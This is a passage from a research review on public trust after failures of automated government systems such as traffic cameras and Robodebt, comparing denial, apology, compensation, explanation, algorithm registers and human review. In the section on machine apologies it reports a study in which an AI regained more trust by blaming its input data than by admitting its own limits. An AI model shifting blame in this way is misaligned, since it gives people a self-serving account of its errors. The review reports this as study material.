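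The paragraph on challenging decisions comes closest to the experience of a driver with a wrong ticket or a Robodebt recipient without old payslips, and it did about as much damage as the other two. But no group read a similar warning about human officials. People who learned that they couldn't challenge a tax inspector might feel just as powerless, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to AI.

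### Readers of a story and drivers with a fine

Most people hear about a camera failure from the news, so a short online story imitates that experience fairly well. Longoni and colleagues based several of their stories on real articles. Because researchers randomly assign the stories, they can also show that a story caused the difference in answers, which no poll taken after a real scandal can do. These experiments are the best available evidence of how bystanders first react.

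These experiments are much weaker evidence about how long that reaction lasts. Participants typically answered within minutes of reading, often for 35 cents. In real life, people hear about a scandal alongside other news and may hear about it again for years. Australians' trust in their public services hardly changed during the Robodebt hearings, which suggests that some of the shifts in these experiments would fade or be too small to notice. But repeated scandals could have a larger effect than one story.

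The errors in the stories were also far worse than those of most camera programmes. In many of the stories, a state review had found that most of the algorithm's calculations were wrong. Even the Baltimore audit judged only about one ticket in ten wrong, and the error rate of England's motorway cameras was far lower. Readers who expect another algorithm to fail after hearing that most decisions were wrong might be unconcerned by a rate like England's, but they might still be concerned if the one example they hear about is as absurd as Daniel Doty's stopped car.

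The researchers also told participants that the machine had failed, whereas drivers in Baltimore heard for months that nearly every ticket was correct. A driver who knows that he wasn't speeding, but whose city insists that he was, may conclude that the city is dishonest rather than that algorithms in general are unreliable.

This makes it hard to guess whether people who were fined would generalise their distrust more than these readers or less. They have lost money or a licence, and may distrust every automated letter they receive afterwards. But they also know more about what happened, which may limit their distrust to the part that failed. George Han, ticketed in New York for parking legally, had reason to blame the cameras' map. The experimental stories also usually end with the error, while a driver like him still has to deal with the agency, and how it treats him may matter more to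 him than whether a machine or a person made the mistake.

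## Experiments on apology, explanation, compensation and oversight

After an error, an agency can deny it, apologise, explain what happened, pay compensation or let someone else check its work. Researchers have tested all these responses, but mostly on people who read about a failure or watched one on video, so how far the results apply to a driver who was wrongly fined is a matter of judgment.

### Why denial is risky

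Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students on business courses a video of a job interview. The recruiter tells a tax accountant that people at her last firm said she filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a failure of honesty). The accountant then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

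A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that either cleared her or found her guilty. The table gives her average integrity rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the first experiment and among students in the second who read that she was found guilty.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, no ruling | Integrity, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 |
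| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked better than a denial after an honest mistake, by about 0.9 standard deviations. After an accusation of cheating, a denial worked better. Kim and colleagues think this is because people know that a competent accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so admitting one barely changes how competent they think she is. But they assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so if she admits to cheating once, they conclude that she is dishonest.

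The most important figure for a public agency is the 2.62, for the accountant who denied an honest mistake and whom the board then found guilty. Her denial made her seem as dishonest as an accountant who had falsified the return deliberately. Students thought her almost as competent as if she had apologised (4.10 against 4.30), but they were much less willing to hire her (2.85 against 4.21).

Baltimore's officials took this risk when they insisted that nearly every ticket was correct. The leaked audit then had much the same role as the accountancy board's ruling. English ministers kept quiet about the fault in their cameras instead of denying it, and this experiment did not test silence. But although the original fault was technical, much of the later argument in Parliament was about the ministers' honesty, because it concerned when they had known.

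Research on disclosing AI use at work has found a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere, describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. People who admitted using AI lost some trust, and those exposed by someone else lost the most.

The experiments also imply that someone who has cheated does better by denying it, at least until there is proof, and afterwards seems no less honest than if she had confessed at once. Kim and colleagues warn that this rewards lying, though after proof students were less willing to hire a cheat who had denied it (2.82) than one who had confessed (4.07). A council that set up a traffic scheme to make money therefore has little reason to admit it before a court forces it to.

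An apology also repaired only part of the damage. In a pilot study with 71 other students, willingness to hire the accountant fell from 5.28 to 3.26 as soon as the recruiter mentioned the alleged mistake. It was 4.56 among students in the main experiment who saw her apologise, with nearly two-thirds of the loss recovered, though this is a rough comparison because the groups were different. The students were meeting the accountant for the first time, whereas drivers usually already have an opinion of their city.

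### Official apologies

In *Faith in the Just Behavior of the Government*, Steele and Blatz (2014) tested President Bill Clinton's 1997 apology for the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades after a cure became available. Steele and Blatz recruited 145 African Americans online and gave them either no apology or one of five increasingly elaborate versions made from Clinton's words.

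All the apologies, especially the longer ones, made the government seem more remorseful and strengthened people's belief that it would respect standards of just behaviour. They did not increase trust or forgiveness, though with only about 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Still, believing that a government will respect standards of just behaviour is close to seeing it as legitimate, since someone can accept that it recognises the rules of fair conduct without being ready to rely on it.

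The best evidence on how an agency should answer criticism comes from *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of a representative sample of 1,568 adults in Denmark. Each read about two of three cases: people poisoned by pesticides on broccoli, a leak of personal data from an unsecured hospital server, and a bank whose computer system overcharged customers. In most versions the regulator had been too lax, but in one version of the bank story it had been too strict.

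The regulator then responded in one of five ways. It declined to comment, said it had kept to acceptable standards, blamed a lack of resources, apologised unconditionally, or accepted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff. In a control group, nobody asked it for a comment. The table shows average trust in the regulator on a scale from 1 to 7. It groups together the two responses that admitted a problem but not responsibility (the appeal to standards and the lack of resources), and does the same for the two that accepted responsibility.

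| Failure | Not asked | Declined to comment | Admitted a problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, too lax | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Personal data, too lax | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Banking, too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Banking, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

When the regulator had been too lax, accepting responsibility raised trust by about half a point, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, compared with declining to comment. But accepting responsibility did significantly better than the control group only in the data case, so much of the benefit may come from not declining to comment.

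An apology alone did not do significantly better than a refusal to comment in any of the cases. Promising more staff and claiming to have kept to acceptable standards each did in two. This fits the accountant's case better than it seems to, because her apology also promised that the mistake wouldn't happen again. An agency that apologizes without saying what it will change may be leaving out the more useful part.

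The success of the appeal to standards is less welcome, because an agency can say that it followed the rules when it did not, or when the rules were bad. South Australia's police thought their method of testing red-light cameras was good enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed. An agency that defends itself this way and is later proved wrong may lose trust, as the accountant did after her denial.

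No response made a significant difference when the regulator had been too strict. This case is arguably the closest to a wrongful fine, since the state does too much in both, although a fine affects a driver more directly than strict regulation affects a bank customer. Aleksovska and colleagues did not measure trust before people read the story, so their results show which response leaves an agency with more trust, but not how much of the lost trust it recovers. Danes also trust their government more than most people do, so a more sceptical public might react differently.

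In a 2018 study by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, a regulator lost less trust if it announced a failure in a press release before newspapers reported it. The study covered only one agency in one country, but if the result holds elsewhere, it counts against the English ministers' decision to wait, even if they only wanted to protect confidence in the cameras.

### Apologies from machines

An agency might also let its software apologise, for example through a chatbot that answers complaints. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, which the consultancy OwnYourAI summarises, reports two experiments on such apologies. An AI or a human expert advised people on either estimating weight, which has a right answer, or scoring attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. After several accurate estimates, the adviser made a large error.

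A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human adviser, on a measure where 0 usually means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully. In the weight task, apologies that gave a reason worked better, and the AI regained more reliance when it blamed the data it had received than when it admitted its own limits.

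A smaller study points the other way. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that accepted the blame as more intelligent and likeable than agents that shifted it to others. But the sample is too small to settle much, and the study measured opinions of the agent, while the larger experiments measured whether people used its advice. Studies agree more on the value of giving a reason. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 online workers generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, though this depended on the type of error.

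Even an effective machine apology could do harm if it draws blame away from the people responsible. Liao (2026), in *承擔責任還是推卸責任*, a Taiwanese master's thesis on teams of humans and AI, found that when an AI had more power in the team, people held it more responsible for an error and its human teammates less responsible. Ozer's experiments with a judge found no such reduction in blame for the human, so the evidence is mixed. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots are not the kind of moral agents that can apologise. When skipped checks lead to a wrongful camera fine, the apology should come from whoever decided to skip them.

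Using AI to draft the official's apology also carries a risk. Lee describes an October 2026 experiment in which 546 people, mostly Chinese students, judged an apology sent to a teacher. The apology seemed less sincere when it showed signs of AI help, and clearer signs had a larger effect. An agency that has to write to thousands of drivers will be tempted to use AI to save time.

### Compensation

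In *Compensating citizens for poor service delivery* (2017), Thomassen, Leliveld and colleagues studied ordinary service failures, such as a driving licence that isn't ready on the agreed day. They ran an experiment with Dutch students and repeated it with an online panel of Americans. The descriptions varied in whether the organisation was public or private, whether it had promised compensation in advance, and whether it paid a small sum after the failure.

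People who received the payment thought the organisation had treated them more fairly, felt less negative and were more satisfied. The effects were similar for public and private organisations, so people don't seem to think it odd for a government office to pay for its mistakes. A promise of compensation alone did not help, and organisations that promised it but didn't pay were judged more harshly.

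Most camera programmes have offered only refunds, which return money that drivers should never have paid. Victoria also paid compensation after the Western Ring Road failure. The experiments suggest that even a small extra payment could improve drivers' opinion of how the agency treated them. But the experiments measured satisfaction and fairness, so drivers who are satisfied with their treatment may still doubt the camera.

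The result for broken promises is relevant to the Dutch childcare scandal, where the state promised generous redress and then kept many victims waiting. But the experiment compared paying with not paying, so it doesn't show how much harm a late payment does. It is also weak evidence about people who lost years of their lives to false debts. As Thomassen and colleagues point out, people who feel a larger loss want more in return, and a token sum might insult them.

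### Explanation

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) is a rare test of a remedy on something close to a working government system. Researchers built a mock version of software that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations and tested it on two representative samples.

The first experiment, with 717 people, compared a procedural explanation, one that gave the rationale for the recommendation, and one that combined the two. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations help in any form, perhaps because people see that the government has made an effort.

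This result should please an agency that wants people to accept its decisions, but it isn't reassuring for the people who receive them. If an explanation increases acceptance regardless of its content, it does so for bad systems as well as good ones. A Robodebt letter with a polite paragraph about matching tax records might have persuaded more people to pay debts they didn't owe. That would have raised the system's perceived legitimacy without changing its normative legitimacy.

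An explanation is more valuable if it helps people notice that a decision is wrong. To challenge his fine, a driver on an English motorway needed to know the speed the camera recorded, the limit it applied and the second at which the sign changed. A general account of how variable speed limits work would not have helped him. The Dutch experiments measured trust and willingness to follow advice, which can both rise without people getting better at spotting mistakes. They also tested a system that had not recently failed in public, and people who have read about a scandal may look at an explanation more critically.

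### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Canada released a register of its federal government's AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries.

Each entry in the register has fields for the system's purpose, main users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources, developer and expected results. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, but they can still cause harm. Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search that flags travellers as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The register has almost no information about how officers check the tool's flags or what they must do when one appears.

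Das and colleagues found that many entries mention expected efficiency gains, but few describe how staff learn to use a system, when they may overrule it or how often it is wrong. Nearly a quarter don't specify their data. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear. Chinook, a much-criticised tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, isn't listed, at least under that name. Another study they cite found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools.

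Das and colleagues conclude that the register lets people see systems but does not help them contest decisions. They worry that this may steady public trust for a while and erode it later, though they analysed documents rather than surveying people. Their criticism would also apply to a camera register, because an entry stating that England's motorway cameras "detect speeding offences" would have been accurate even during the years when some of them used the wrong speed limit.

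A driver would learn more from a register that listed each system's error rate, its known faults and the date the agency discovered each fault. Maryland's requirement to report the number of voided tickets for every camera comes closer to this than Canada's register does. But Canada's practice of naming suppliers could be useful after a scandal. Longoni's experiments suggest that people assume government algorithms resemble one another, and a list of suppliers would show them where they do.

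### Human review and independent rulings

In one of Longoni's experiments, people expected fewer errors from an algorithm when a person would make the final decision. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, listed by the Social Science Research Council) tested whether such a person does correct the errors. Education experts reviewed identical student work, and each piece came with a deliberately wrong score labelled as coming from either a person or an AI.

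When a score was too harsh, the experts' corrected mark was 22 per cent further from the right one if they thought the score came from an AI. An expert who ended up five marks too low after correcting a person would end up about six too low after correcting a machine. The difference is modest, but it suggests that reviewers may undercorrect wrongful penalties issued by machines, and it supports Green's view that human review delivers less than agencies promise. The effect could be smaller for camera reviewers, because marking an essay takes more judgment than looking at a photograph of a stationary car.

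These studies did not test an independent commissioner like Victoria's. The closest equivalent is the accountancy board in the second experiment by Kim and colleagues. After the accountant denied incompetence and the board's independent audit cleared her, willingness to hire her averaged 5.31. The average was 5.28 in the pilot study, before anyone had accused her, and 4.22 in the first experiment, where students had only her denial to go on. The groups were different, so the closeness of 5.31 to 5.28 may be partly luck.

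This favours having somebody independent available before a scandal starts. Victoria's commissioner was in the same position as the board when he reported on the 2017 virus. But an independent ruling helps the accused only when it clears them, so an agency that expects an unfavourable ruling has reason to avoid one. The decision to investigate therefore shouldn't be left to the agency.

### Correction after a real failure

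*Crisis and Correction* (2025) studies a vaccine crisis that broke out in China in 2018, while researchers were conducting a nationally representative face-to-face survey. The government then took steps to correct the problem, and the researchers could compare the answers people gave at different stages.

The crisis reduced trust in the government everywhere. The correction raised it again, except in cities that had been through a similar crisis and correction in 2016. The researchers favour the explanation that people who have lived through a failure judge official claims against what they remember. Residents of those cities also had good reason to doubt the second correction, since the first had not prevented another crisis.

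The size of these changes might not carry over to a democracy, because China's government controls the news and people there may hesitate to criticise it to an interviewer. "First-hand" here means living in an affected city, and many of those residents had presumably suffered no harm themselves. But the finding is relevant to England, where ministers had already approved a fix when tests found a possible second fault in the same cameras. Drivers who remember the first assurance are likely to trust the next one less.

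The Chinese survey sampled different people before and after each event, but following the same people shows more directly whether trust returns. Steele and Blatz cite a study that followed Chinese Canadians after Canada apologised for a tax it had once charged Chinese immigrants, and found no lasting effect on forgiveness. *AI apology* (2025), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, calls for more attention to long-term outcomes.

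### Where the causal evidence lies

The table lists the effects that randomised experiments have found and the settings in which they found them.

| Remedy | Effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Apology with a promise to improve | Seems more honest than a denial, after a mistake | Students judging a job applicant |
| Accepting responsibility | More trust than declining to comment | Danes reading about a lax regulator |
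| Small payment | Seems fairer, more satisfaction | Dutch students and Americans judging poor service |
| Explanation | More trust, more willingness to follow advice | Dutch adults using a mock police system |
| A person making the final decision | Lower expectation of error | Readers of a story about disability benefits |
| Independent ruling of innocence | More trust than a ruling of guilt | Students judging a job applicant |

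This section omits public registers because the Canadian study did not measure their effect on trust. The evidence on official correction in China relies on the timing of events rather than random assignment, which makes it weaker but closer to real life.

Queensland's letter trial is the only randomised study in this field that sent anything to drivers with real fines, and most of those drivers had presumably been speeding. For people fined despite doing nothing wrong, the evidence for any of these remedies still comes from students, survey respondents and readers of short stories, who were commenting on somebody else's situation.
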